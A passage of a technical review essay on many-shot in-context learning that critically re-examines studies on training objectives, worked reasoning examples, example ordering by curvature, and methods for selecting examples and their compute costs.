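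Zhang and colleagues, who blame the training objective and noisy examples, cite Agarwal and others' observation that the negative log-likelihood can keep falling as examples are added while performance on the task gets worse. Their method, DrICL, computes the loss on each answer twice, once with the earlier examples visible (L_many) and once with them masked (L_zero), and minimises

L = (1 + α)·L_many + (1 − α)·L_zero

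A positive α puts more weight on answering with examples. The aim is to make L_many smaller than L_zero, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because it only changes how much each loss counts.

For the noise, DrICL splits the list of examples into windows and multiplies the loss on example k, Lₖ, by

Aₖ = exp((Lₖ − L_prev) / γ)

where L_prev is the average loss on a few examples sampled from the previous window and γ sets how strongly the weights react. Zhang and colleagues want to stop examples with sudden jumps in loss from disrupting the training. As printed, the formula does the opposite. If the previous average is 0.5 and a mislabelled example has a loss of 1.5, then with γ = 1 its weight is about 2.7, so the noisy example counts for more. Either the sign is wrong in the paper, or any benefit comes from concentrating on hard examples.

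The results suggest that the two additions are not the main source of the improvement. On a set of news articles outside the training data, the word-overlap score of Llama-2 7B's summaries fell from 0.29 with no examples to 0.07 with five. After ordinary instruction tuning, it fell from 0.34 to 0.11. With DrICL it fell only from 0.34 to 0.31, but MetaICL, an older method that also trains on prompts with examples, did slightly better at 0.33. On two search tasks, DrICL averaged three or four points more than MetaICL. Training with examples in the prompt seems to prevent most of the decline, which fits the improvement Li and colleagues got from similar training in EVALM. These tests stop at five examples, so they provide little evidence about prompts with hundreds.

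Other remedies do not change the model's weights. *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023) gives each example its own weight when the model answers. Without this weighting, the accuracy of small models tended to fall as examples were added. With it, accuracy was steadier, though the main tests used only 8 and 16 examples. A developer can also use fewer, better-chosen examples, as Wan and colleagues did.

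*AdapShot*, which chooses the number of examples separately for each question, provides some evidence from 2026. A model with 32 billion parameters answered 86.4% of questions exactly right with about 60 examples, against 67.9% with a fixed 256. The method changes which examples the model sees as well as how many, so length may account for only part of the gap. The results for openPangu, a model with 1 billion parameters, are easier to interpret:

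| Examples in the prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.687 | 0.502 | 0.221 | 0.679 |
| 8 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.246 | 0.699 |
| 128 | 0.182 | 0.413 | 0.172 | 0.546 |

Eight examples made almost no difference, so the model had little to gain from more, and with 128 it did worse than with none on all four tasks. Bertsch and colleagues described a similar pattern in their reply, where the tasks that suffer from long prompts were not benefiting from short ones either. A large current model would probably handle 128 examples easily. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on a test with a million tokens, so the lengths at which the 2024 models failed are a poor guide to the limits of the best models now. For a small model, though, testing none, eight and 128 examples on a few hundred held-out questions takes little compute, and here it would have prevented a drop from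 68.7% to 18.2%.

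## Worked solutions to reasoning problems as examples

Extra mathematics examples in the prompt barely helped most models on ManyICLBench, but those were 2024 models that begin answering immediately. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate thinking first, so these models might benefit more from worked solutions. Tsz Ting Chung and colleagues tested this in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written steps that lead from a problem to its answer, also called a rationale. Each of their reasoning examples has a problem, a rationale and an answer, and the model must write a rationale and an answer for the new problem.

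Far fewer examples fit in a prompt when each one includes a rationale. A geometry example in the study can be about 30 times as long as a bank query from Banking-77, or some 820 tokens compared with about 27. Chung and colleagues stopped at 128 examples, which at that length take up about 105,000 tokens of a 131,000-token window.

Most of the reasoning problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, mainly its geometry and number theory sections. DetectiveQA added questions about detective novels, each with the relevant evidence from the story. The ordinary models were two versions of Llama and two of Qwen2.5. The reasoning models were Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, QwQ with 32 billion, and DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion. Unless stated otherwise, the rationales below are the ones supplied with the data sets. (Rationales that a model wrote itself often worked better.)

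### Which models gain

The ordinary models improved steadily on classification as the number of examples grew, but their scores on reasoning problems were unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate in mathematics, so small size can't be the only reason. The reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128, and it used 24% fewer thinking tokens.

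DeepSeek-R1's improvement is a little surprising, because *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model behaves erratically and sometimes writes nonsense when its input is too long. The prompts here, at roughly 100,000 tokens, were evidently not long enough to cause this.

The two kinds of model differ less clearly than Chung and colleagues suggest. Their main chart of the ordinary models rescales every curve to the same spread, so a fluctuation of one point looks as large as a fall of twenty. An appendix gives the actual scores, averaged over five random orders of the same examples, with the standard deviation between orders after each ±.

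| Model | Task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 (reasoning) or 90 (ordinary) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | Number theory | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 0.8 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Number theory | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 85.2 ± 0.5 | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 86.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | Geometry | 58.4 ± 0.8 | 59.0 ± 0.9 | 57.7 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Geometry | 23.6 ± 3.6 | 22.2 ± 8.1 | 26.0 ± 6.4 | 32.8 ± 6.3 |

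Qwen3-14B gains almost five points and Qwen2.5-14B loses one, as the paper's account predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, gains nine points, more than either reasoning model. The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

The reasoning models have exceptions too. Qwen3-14B scored 66.2%, 65.8%, 65.1% and 73.1% on geometry with 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples, so the entire gain came with the last doubling. Its score on DetectiveQA fell from 76.0% to 72.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Chung and colleagues added for a later experiment, stayed between 74.7% and 76.0% on geometry but rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on DetectiveQA.

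To check whether a model needs thinking to use the examples, they gave the Qwen3 models 128 examples, both with thinking switched on and with it switched off. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model | Thinking | Geometry | Number theory | DetectiveQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | on | 73.07 | 91.30 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 65.76 | 88.15 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 67.01 | 84.63 | 69.48 |
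| Qwen3-8B | off | 62.63 | 79.81 | 66.88 |

Thinking helped in five of the six comparisons. But it would probably help with mathematics whatever the prompt contained, so this doesn't show that the models need it to learn from examples. Showing that would also require comparing results with thinking on and off at 16 examples, and that comparison is missing. If Qwen3-14B without thinking also gained seven points on geometry between 16 and 128 examples, thinking would be adding the same amount with 16 examples as with 128, and its benefit would have nothing to do with the examples.

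### Similar questions, different solutions

If long prompts help mainly through lookup, picking similar questions on purpose should help even more. Chung and colleagues turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each test question, they built one prompt from the most similar training questions and another from the least similar.

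On average across five models, the similar examples did better on Banking-77, but on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA they did worse than both the dissimilar and the unselected examples. The reasoning models and the ordinary models showed the same pattern when averaged separately.

One geometry problem from the paper shows how an example that resembles the problem can mislead a model. A right triangle has short sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at a right angle and divides it in two, and the task is to find the longer piece. The longest side is 100. Two of the triangles in the drawing have the same shape, so the longer piece is to 80 as 80 is to 100, which makes it 64. The problem retrieved as an example also joins several right triangles and asks for a length, but its triangles have 60° angles, so its solution halves a side twice, from 24 to 12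 to 6. Halving doesn't solve the first problem, but Chung and colleagues report that a model shown this example tends to reuse its steps.

This goes further than the result of Zou and colleagues, who found that removing similar mathematics problems made hardly any difference. Similar questions usually have the same label in classification, but similar mathematics problems can need different methods, and the model has to carry over a method.

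The order of the examples may have exaggerated the harm. The similar set began with the closest match and ended with the weakest, next to the new question, while the dissimilar set ended with its least dissimilar example. Gao and Gao found that the attention heads that read the examples give more weight to later positions, and that the last example gets roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, other things being equal. The start is therefore a poor position for the best match, although in Gao and Gao's twelve-example prompts other heads cancelled this bias on average. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the Banking-77 prompts used the same order and similar examples still gave better results.

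Another possibility is that a prompt full of near-identical problems covers fewer methods, which could hurt performance even if none of the solutions misled the model. Ranking examples by how similar their rationales are to the correct solution would help distinguish between the two explanations. This ranking couldn't be used in practice, because nobody has the solution to a new problem in advance.

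Selecting examples did not help much in short prompts either. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, chose eight worked solutions by similarity, variety, complexity and several other criteria. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, recent models mostly did as well or better with no examples.

### Replacing the rationales

To test more directly what the rationales contribute, Chung and colleagues kept all the questions and final answers in their geometry prompts but replaced every rationale with the one from the first example. If the models learn methods from the solutions, this change should hurt performance, and hurt it more when the prompt has more examples.

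| Model | Rationales | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | each problem's own | 57.62 | 67.01 | 9.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | all from the first example | 57.62 | 65.76 | 8.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | each problem's own | 66.17 | 73.07 | 6.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | all from the first example | 67.01 | 70.56 | 3.55 |

With 16 examples, the replacement made no difference to the smaller model and slightly improved the larger one's results. With 128, it worsened both models' results. Chung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models take in the procedures once the prompt contains enough of them.

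The last column of the table, calculated from the reported scores, shows that Qwen3-8B kept 87% of its gain even though 127 of the 128 rationales belonged to a different problem, and Qwen3-14B kept about half. This suggests a more modest conclusion, because much of the benefit must come from something other than correct solutions, such as the questions, the form of the answers, or some effect of the long prompt itself.

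The losses are also small. The percentages imply that, out of 479 questions, the smaller model answered six fewer correctly and the larger one twelve fewer. A second run could easily change a difference of six. And the test may measure the harm from bad solutions instead of the value of good ones, because the spoiled prompt contains 127 arguments that don't lead to the answers after them. Shuffling the rationales among the problems would be a useful addition, because it would keep every method in the prompt and break only the link between each problem and its solution.

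### Does order matter more in longer prompts?

In classification, the order of the examples matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues expected order to matter more as worked solutions are added, because a student who learns from a series of lessons depends on their sequence. They put the same examples in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of the scores. It stayed low on classification, but on reasoning problems it grew with the number of examples, for both an ordinary model and a reasoning model.

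They repeated the experiment with freshly drawn examples, and the results, shown in the first table, give only partial support. The spread for Qwen2.5-14B rises at every step, from 0.8 to 1.6 points. The spread for Qwen3-14B does not increase. Llama 3.1 8B has by far the largest spread, but it peaks at 32 examples.

Five orders are too few to measure a spread well. Two standard deviations based on five scores each have to differ by a factor of about three before chance is an unlikely explanation, and no row of the table contains a difference that large. Randomness in the answers may also account for much of the spread. The models ran on their developers' recommended settings, which for reasoning models usually involve some random choice of words. If Qwen3-14B had an even chance of answering 54 of the 540 number theory questions correctly, its score would vary with a standard deviation of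 about 0.7 points even if the order never changed. That is close to the 0.8 or so in most of its row. Running one order five times would have shown how much of the spread comes from order.

### Curvature

To explain why some orders work better, Chung and colleagues treat the prompt as a path. They embed each whole example, including its rationale and answer, and reduce the embedding to fewer dimensions. Each example becomes a point, with similar examples close together, and the path connects the points in prompt order. Curvature measures how sharply the path turns.

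If eᵢ is the position of example i, the step that leads to it is vᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁. The turn at example i is the angle between the step that arrives there and the step that leaves:

θᵢ = arccos( vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ₊₁‖) )

The total curvature of an order is the sum of these angles from the second example to the second-to-last. Three examples at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a line, so the turn is 0°. Placing the third at (1, 1) instead makes the turn 90°, and placing it at (0, 0) makes it 180°. The path would turn sharply if a prompt went from problems about triangles to problems about circles and back to triangles, but it would be nearly straight if the prompt went from triangles to triangles inside circles, and then to circles.

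Across random orders of 128 examples, accuracy and curvature had a correlation of −0.55, so smoother orders tended to give higher accuracy. By subject, the correlation was −0.55 for geometry, −0.47 for number theory and −0.63 for counting and probability. The orders came from the earlier experiment, which used only five. If each correlation rests on five points, it would have to be stronger than about −0.88 to pass the usual test of significance.

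Chung and colleagues also use curvature to argue that order should matter more in longer prompts, because a random order of many examples is more likely to contain abrupt jumps. The argument doesn't work as stated, because the expected size of a turn in a random order is the same whether the prompt has 16 examples or 128. It is about 120° on a map with many dimensions, since a random step away from an example tends to lead back towards the middle. Every random order has more sharp turns in a longer prompt, but the average turn differs less from one order to another. If accuracy depended on average curvature, the measure used in the correlation, order should matter less as the prompt grows, unless the model also becomes much more sensitive to curvature.

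### Ordering examples to reduce curvature

The ordering method in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection or CDS, looks for a smooth path through a given set of examples. Despite its name, it selects nothing. Trying every order is impossible, since even 16 examples have about 21 trillion, so it borrows a shortcut from the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities:

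1. Compute a compressed embedding of each complete example.
2. Give every move between examples a cost, which is the distance between them plus a penalty for a sharp turn. The distance matters because a path can be perfectly straight and still leap across the map.
3. Build a first route by always moving to the cheapest remaining example.
4. Improve the route by repeatedly replacing two of its links with a cheaper pair, until no such swap helps.
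5. Cut the finished loop open, and use the resulting list as the order of the prompt.

This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor for 128 examples. The order doesn't depend on the new question, so a key-value cache of the examples can be reused across questions. The method also suits written answers, such as geometry solutions, that don't come from a fixed list of labels. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that most earlier ordering methods need such a list because they judge an order by the model's predictions over it.

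The table shows how many points CDS added to or took from the score with the original order.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +5.4 | +0.2 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | −0.6 | +2.5 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
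| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +2.6 |

The average gain is 1.6 points, and 5 of the 24 scores went down. The paper's headline figure of 5.42 points is the best result in the table, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples. That gain almost disappears with 128 examples. With a different embedding model, it shrinks to 1.5 points at 64 examples, and at 128 the method does 0.7 points worse than the original order. The average gain over all tasks drops from 3.0 points at 64 examples to 1.1 at 128, which is hard to reconcile with order mattering more as the number of examples grows.

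With the smoother order, GPT-5.2 actually did best on geometry with the fewest examples. It scored 81.2% with 16 and 76.0% with 128.

Each gain is measured against a single original order, which may have scored unusually high or low by chance. The average of several random orders would be a fairer baseline. Such averages exist for Qwen3-14B on number theory, though for a different sample of examples, and they are 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than the CDS scores at every length.

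A control experiment gives better evidence for curvature. Chung and colleagues changed the objective so that the method still kept similar examples close together but preferred sharp turns. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons on geometry and number theory, by 2.7 points on average. Grouping similar examples can't explain the difference, since both versions do it. But some of the difference comes from the sharp order lowering accuracy. On number theory with 16 examples, Qwen3-14B scored 86.7% with the original order, 85.4% with the smooth one and 79.3% with the sharp one. Avoiding sharp turns may matter more than finding a very smooth order.

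Chung and colleagues compare a smooth prompt to a textbook that moves from basic ideas to advanced ones. Curvature doesn't capture the direction of that progression, because a path has the same turns both ways. A prompt that runs from the hardest problems to the easiest is as smooth as the same prompt in reverse order.

### Learning at test time, or picking up a format

Chung and colleagues interpret their results as learning at test time, in which the prompt serves as training data and the model adapts as it processes the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model mostly learns from the examples how to present its answers.

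Evidence for the simpler explanation dates back to early work on rationales. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), worked examples of common-sense questions improved a model's arithmetic when both tasks were multiple choice, but helped much less when the answer formats differed. Cheng and colleagues later found that widely used scoring software for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer. Models without examples often put the answer in a LaTeX box, as instructed, and the software misread it. After the researchers corrected this error, prompts without examples scored higher than prompts with them. Masking half the words in the worked solutions also did little harm in most cases, especially to the largest Qwen2.5 model.

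The Chung experiments avoid the most basic form of this problem, because their mathematics prompt asks for a boxed answer and their scoring puts answers into a standard form. But an answer still has to match the reference exactly. GPT-5.2 scored only about 75% on competition geometry, which is surprisingly low for such a strong model, and some of the rejected answers may have been correct but written differently. If so, 128 examples could raise the score simply by showing the expected notation many times. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain when the rationales were removed, since the final answers were still in the prompt. Having a person check a sample of the rejected answers would settle this with little effort.

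The 24% cut in thinking is ambiguous for a similar reason. Chung and colleagues take it to mean that the model has learned the procedures and has less to work out. The model may instead be copying the brevity of the worked solutions. *LittleLearner* (2026) tested examples in several styles on a 5-billion-parameter model whose mathematics stopped at about fifth grade. The examples changed how the model wrote, but none enabled it to do mathematics beyond that level.

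Other studies cast doubt on the idea that reasoning models benefit most. Cheng and colleagues found that worked solutions helped weak or old models such as Llama-2 7B, even after they corrected the scoring, but had no effect on stronger ones. Llama 3.1 8B's nine-point rise on geometry fits that pattern. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models judged how difficult texts are to read. A first example per class raised the correlation with the true ranking by 0.080 when models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that going from zero to five examples did not reliably help on complex problems that mix logic and arithmetic, and sometimes hurt. All three studies used far fewer examples than Chung and colleagues, whose tables start at 16, so they can't rule out a benefit that appears only in long prompts.

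The format explanation has limits too. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of mathematics and asks models to work out the new rule from examples alone, so they can't rely on what they already know. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples, then levelled off in tests of up to 512. Qwen2.5 7B, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 19.0% with no examples to 34.7% with 64, while versions with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer learned nothing. Models can therefore learn mathematics from a prompt that contains something new to them, even if they aren't reasoning models. Competition geometry may contain little that Qwen3 hadn't already seen in training, which would make learning hard to observe there.

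The original code for *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* would make it easier to test the ordering results independently. In May 2026, one of the researchers promised on the paper's discussion page to release the code within a week and post a link there, but the page still had no link in June.

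## Choosing and ordering the examples

A developer with 10,000 labelled bank queries and room for 1,000 in the prompt has to choose which to include. They can draw one random sample and use it for every question, or they can search the collection for the examples closest to each new question. With the second method, the model has to process a new prompt every time.

Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with examples chosen by BM25, the word-matching search method that Zou and colleagues also used. On Banking-77, accuracy was 51.5 points higher with one BM25-chosen example than with one random example. With 1,500 examples, the difference was only 4.9 points.

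BM25's lead over random selection shrinks as the prompt grows because a larger random sample is more likely to include close matches. If ten of the 10,003 training queries closely match a question, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,500 has about an 80% chance. BM25 picks its best matches first, and once no remaining example shares a meaningful word with the question, the rest of its picks are random. If the whole collection fits in the prompt, both methods include the same examples.

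The next table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how many points BM25 added to accuracy when each model's context window was full.

| Data set | Llama-2, 4k | Llama-2, 32k | Llama-2, 80k | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC | 5.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| TREC-fine | 17.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| NLU | 11.5 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Banking-77 | 36.0 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
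| Clinic-150 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Bertsch and colleagues compared randomly chosen examples with examples retrieved by BM25. In the longest prompts, random selection lowered the score of the 80,000-token Llama-2 by at most 5 points, but it lowered Mistral's by 9 points on TREC-fine with about 1,100 examples. The Mistral result contradicts the paper's statement that the loss is never more than 5 points. On summaries, BM25 did not help the long-context models.

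Choosing examples well can also make up for a short context window. On Banking-77, the original Llama-2 scored 92.4% with about 100 examples chosen by search, while the 80,000-token version scored 88.0% with 1,750 random ones. The shorter prompt also scored higher on NLU and TREC-fine. But the Banking-77 comparison favours the search, which draws on all 10,003 labelled queries, while the random prompt needs labels for only 1,750. Somebody who still has to pay for labels can't count on the same advantage.

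### Shuffled and sorted examples

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether order matters by shuffling the examples in a prompt and counting how many of the model's answers changed. On every classification dataset, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. This may be partly because a model given 1,000 examples is more confident in its answers, so small changes to the prompt rarely alter them.

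Yet grouping the examples by label, as noted earlier, lowered the score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. Both results can hold because random shuffles almost always mix the labels well, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of sorting. If the labels were equally common, 50 neighbouring examples in a random order would contain about 43 of the 151 labels, and nearly every other random order would be similar. In the sorted prompt, 50 neighbouring examples would contain only seven or eight labels.

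The damage from sorting also grows with the number of examples. With 100 examples from Clinic-150, most labels in the prompt appear only once, so sorting groups few examples together. With 1,169, it puts about eight examples of each label in a row.

Recency could contribute to the damage, along with the lack of nearby examples with other labels. A sorted prompt ends with several examples of the same label, and Kossen and colleagues found that models lean towards the labels they saw last. If recency were the main cause, the wrong answers would cluster on the labels at the end of the prompt, which would be easy to check. Either way, it is worth shuffling the examples, because data files often list one category after another, and pasting such a file straight into a prompt produces the harmful order.

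Other kinds of sorting seem harmless. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) put the examples most similar to the question either first or last, and average scores stayed within a point of those for random order. Worked solutions may be an exception. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that their order matters more as their number grows, but its evidence is limited.

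### Does selection help stronger models?

Baek and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether example-selection methods developed for few-shot prompts still work on models with long context windows. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 data sets: six for translation, three for summarization, four for reasoning and five for classification. In the main comparison, each prompt held 64 examples.

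Researchers compared random choice with four alternatives. One picked the examples most similar to the question. Another picked a varied set by sorting the collection into clusters and taking one example from each. A third used only difficult examples, as rated by a Gemini model. The last arranged examples from easiest to hardest.

Baek and colleagues compared four selection methods with random choice, using three models and 18 data sets. Only 18 of the 216 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Three newer selection methods did no better. They conclude that careful selection brings little or no benefit once the model can take many examples.

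The conclusion holds better for some tasks than others. Of the 18 significant gains, 13 came from the 60 comparisons on classification. The other 156 comparisons produced five, about as many as expected by chance. On classification, the varied sets did best, with gains in 6 of 15 cases, while the most similar examples helped in 3.

The researchers ran each translation and summarization test only three times, so a lack of significance there is weak evidence. But the gains were also small. On the 15 data sets outside summarization, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 57.4 with random examples and 58.6 with whichever selection method did best on each data set. Picking the best method afterwards exaggerates even that gain. The largest improvement was from 66.1 to 70.9, on a test of relations between people in dialogue.

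To explain the result, Baek and colleagues turned each example into an embedding and measured the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses the points. In almost every data set, 64 examples enclosed more than 80% of the volume of the full collection. Enclosed volume is a poor measure of whether a prompt contains what is needed to answer a question, because a few points near the outer edge can enclose a large volume and leave most of the interior empty, including the area around the question.

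They also suggest that Bertsch and colleagues found search useful because Llama-2's shorter window limited the number of examples. That can't be the main reason, because Llama-2 still gained almost five points from BM25 with 1,500 examples, many more than the 64 at which Gemini gained little. Model strength is a likelier explanation, since Gemini probably needs a near match less often than a 7-billion-parameter model does.

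A weaker model on an unfamiliar task might therefore still benefit from having its examples chosen for it. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tests a Mistral model on detecting illicit promotions. Choosing examples by word matching or by embeddings beat random choice at almost every number of examples. The gap was largest with eight examples or fewer but remained substantial at higher counts.

### One chosen set for every question

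Selection doesn't have to produce a new prompt for each question. A developer can look for a single set that works well across the task and then reuse it, as with a random sample. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, do this by assuming that examples that are good for fine-tuning are also good for prompting. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed DrICL.)

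Their method looks for a small set that would push a model in the same direction during training as the full data set does. It uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how each trainable value should change to reduce the model's error on an example. The method works as follows:

1. Take a small model, such as Qwen2.5-3B, and put a few trainable vectors in front of the input, where the examples would normally go. The model's own weights stay fixed.
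2. Train these vectors on the full data set for ten passes, and save a copy at the start and after each pass.
3. For each training example, compute the gradient at all 11 saved stages and join the results into one long list, G.
4. Build the set one example at a time, always adding the example that brings the set's average G closest to the average for the full data set.
5. Try to improve the set by swapping a chosen example for an unchosen one, up to 32 times.
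6. Put the chosen examples into the prompt of a larger model.

If the full data set has N examples and the chosen set has n, the quantity to minimise is the distance

‖ (1/N)·Σ_all G − (1/n)·Σ_chosen G ‖

Suppose a data set has three examples, with gradients (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The target is their average, (2, 1). The two identical examples average (3, 0), which is 1.41 from the target. One of them and the third example average (1.5, 1.5), which is 0.71 from the target. The method therefore picks a mixed pair, whereas a method that scored each example separately could easily pick both duplicates.

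Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nine data sets with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Llama 3 70B averaged 58.9% with the chosen examples and 54.0% with random ones, and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 58.1% and 53.2%. The median gains were smaller, at 3.7 and 1.9 points, because a few data sets improved a great deal. Average gains on five closed models ranged from 1.2 to 2.3 points, which shows that a set chosen with one small model can work for models from other developers.

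Four of the data sets were large enough for prompts with 1,024 examples. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's scores in percent.

| Task | 128 random | 128 chosen | 1,024 random | 1,024 chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 61.6 | 77.3 | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag: common-sense reasoning | 86.6 | 87.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Break: formal representation of a question | 36.7 | 37.1 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
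| SMCalFlow: formal representation of a request | 38.2 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 52.8 |

(For 128 random examples on MNLI, the paper's main results give 58.2 instead.)

On SMCalFlow, choosing 128 examples carefully added two points, while using 1,024 random ones added more than 14. With the longer prompt, selection hardly mattered. On MNLI, however, more examples made the model worse, and the 128 chosen ones beat every other option by a wide margin. So a developer should check whether adding examples still raises the score before spending effort on selection.

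It is less clear what makes the chosen sets better. Their labels matched the test set's label distribution more closely than those of random samples did. A random sample with a fixed quota for each label would also achieve this without using gradients, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The gradients probably contribute, because choosing examples with the greatest possible mismatch gave much worse results than random choice.

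A bad selection rule can sharply lower a model's score. One rule in the same study picked the examples whose words overlapped most with the rest of the training set. On MTOP, another task whose answers are formal representations, it cut Llama 3 70B's score from 44.7% to 8.4%. Examples that resemble the rest of the training set may well resemble one another too, which would leave most of the task uncovered.

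The gradient method also needs labels for the whole training set. With 50,000 examples, training took about 30 to 40 GPU-hours in total across eight GPUs. That is three to four times as much as training the added vectors alone, but the developer only has to do it once.

### A few influential examples

Wan and colleagues chose their sets of examples by testing them directly. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, they found that fewer than 20 of the 42 examples worked almost as well as all 42, so they attribute much of the gain from long prompts to a few influential examples.

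Wan and colleagues use Bayesian optimization to find such a set automatically. Like their ranking of examples, the procedure starts from random subsets and a fitted statistical model, but it then uses the model's predictions to choose which subset to test next. They allowed 32 tests per search. The search also favors smaller subsets, which are less likely to suit the questions used for testing just by chance.

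Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 79.6% on 16 reasoning tasks when the prompt held every example it had solved correctly from a pool of 75, and 82.1% with only the selected subsets. Most of this gain came from one task, tracking objects as people swap them, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 95.8%. The average gain on the other 15 tasks was 0.4 points, and accuracy fell on seven of them, including a five-point drop on the pronoun task.

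These results support the claim that a long prompt often contains many examples the model doesn't need, but they are weaker evidence that removing those examples raises accuracy. The searches also scored each subset on the same 75 questions that supplied the examples, so some of the winning subsets probably scored best by chance. Larger gains came only after Wan and colleagues used the chosen examples to generate new solutions to the other questions.

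### Paying for a different prompt

For tasks where near matches do help, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combine the two approaches. Every prompt starts with the same large set of examples, which the system processes once and stores. The 20 examples most similar to the question come after it. The fixed part is either random or a varied set based on clusters of the test questions. (The clusters use the questions without their answers, but a developer still needs to know roughly what users will ask.)

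The tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four data sets: TREC-fine, school mathematics, inference between sentences and choosing software tools. Prompts held 50 to 200 examples. Prompts that mixed similar and random examples matched those with only similar examples on the data sets where similarity worked best, and beat them on inference and tool choice. On tool choice, similar examples alone did no better than no examples, while random ones helped and the mixture helped more.

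Golchin and colleagues estimate the compute a prompt needs by counting the comparisons that attention makes. If a prompt has n tokens and m of them are new for this question, attention makes roughly m × n comparisons. The table applies this estimate to prompts in which the question is as long as one example, and measures length in examples.

| Prompt | 50 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---:|---:|
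| All chosen for the question | 2,601 | 40,401 |
| 20 chosen, the rest fixed | 1,071 | 4,221 |
| All fixed | 51 | 201 |

A fully chosen prompt takes 2.4 times as much computation as the mixture with 50 examples and 9.6 times as much with 200, close to the factors of two and ten that Golchin and colleagues report. They also describe the mixture as needing about as much computation as a fixed prompt, but here it needs 21 times as much. For both, computation grows in proportion to the length of the fixed part, but the mixture has 21 times as much new text to process. Fewer similar examples might be enough. Zhang and colleagues added only four to their 128 fixed ones, and results still improved on most data sets.

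Golchin and colleagues also tried the method on three reasoning tasks with a pool of only 100 examples. With so small a pool, the similar examples often repeated ones already in the fixed part of the prompt. At the best proportion of similar examples, scores were about 3% to 6% higher than with the whole pool in the prompt. If the effect is real, repeating an example near the question can help. But each test had only 150 questions, and they reported the best of several proportions, so chance could account for much of the gain.

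By the same estimate, choosing 100 examples for each question in the earlier Banking-77 comparison takes about 10,200 units of attention compute, while reusing a stored set of 1,750 random examples takes about 1,750. The chosen prompt was 4.4 points more accurate but used nearly six times as much attention compute. The difference in total compute is larger, because the rest of the computation grows with the number of new tokens, and the chosen prompt has about a hundred times as many. However, the chosen prompt is shorter and takes up much less memory. *AdapShot* reduces the compute needed to choose examples for each question by storing each example's keys and values separately and rearranging them for each question. It reports running 3.2 times as fast as an ordinary prompt with 256 examples.

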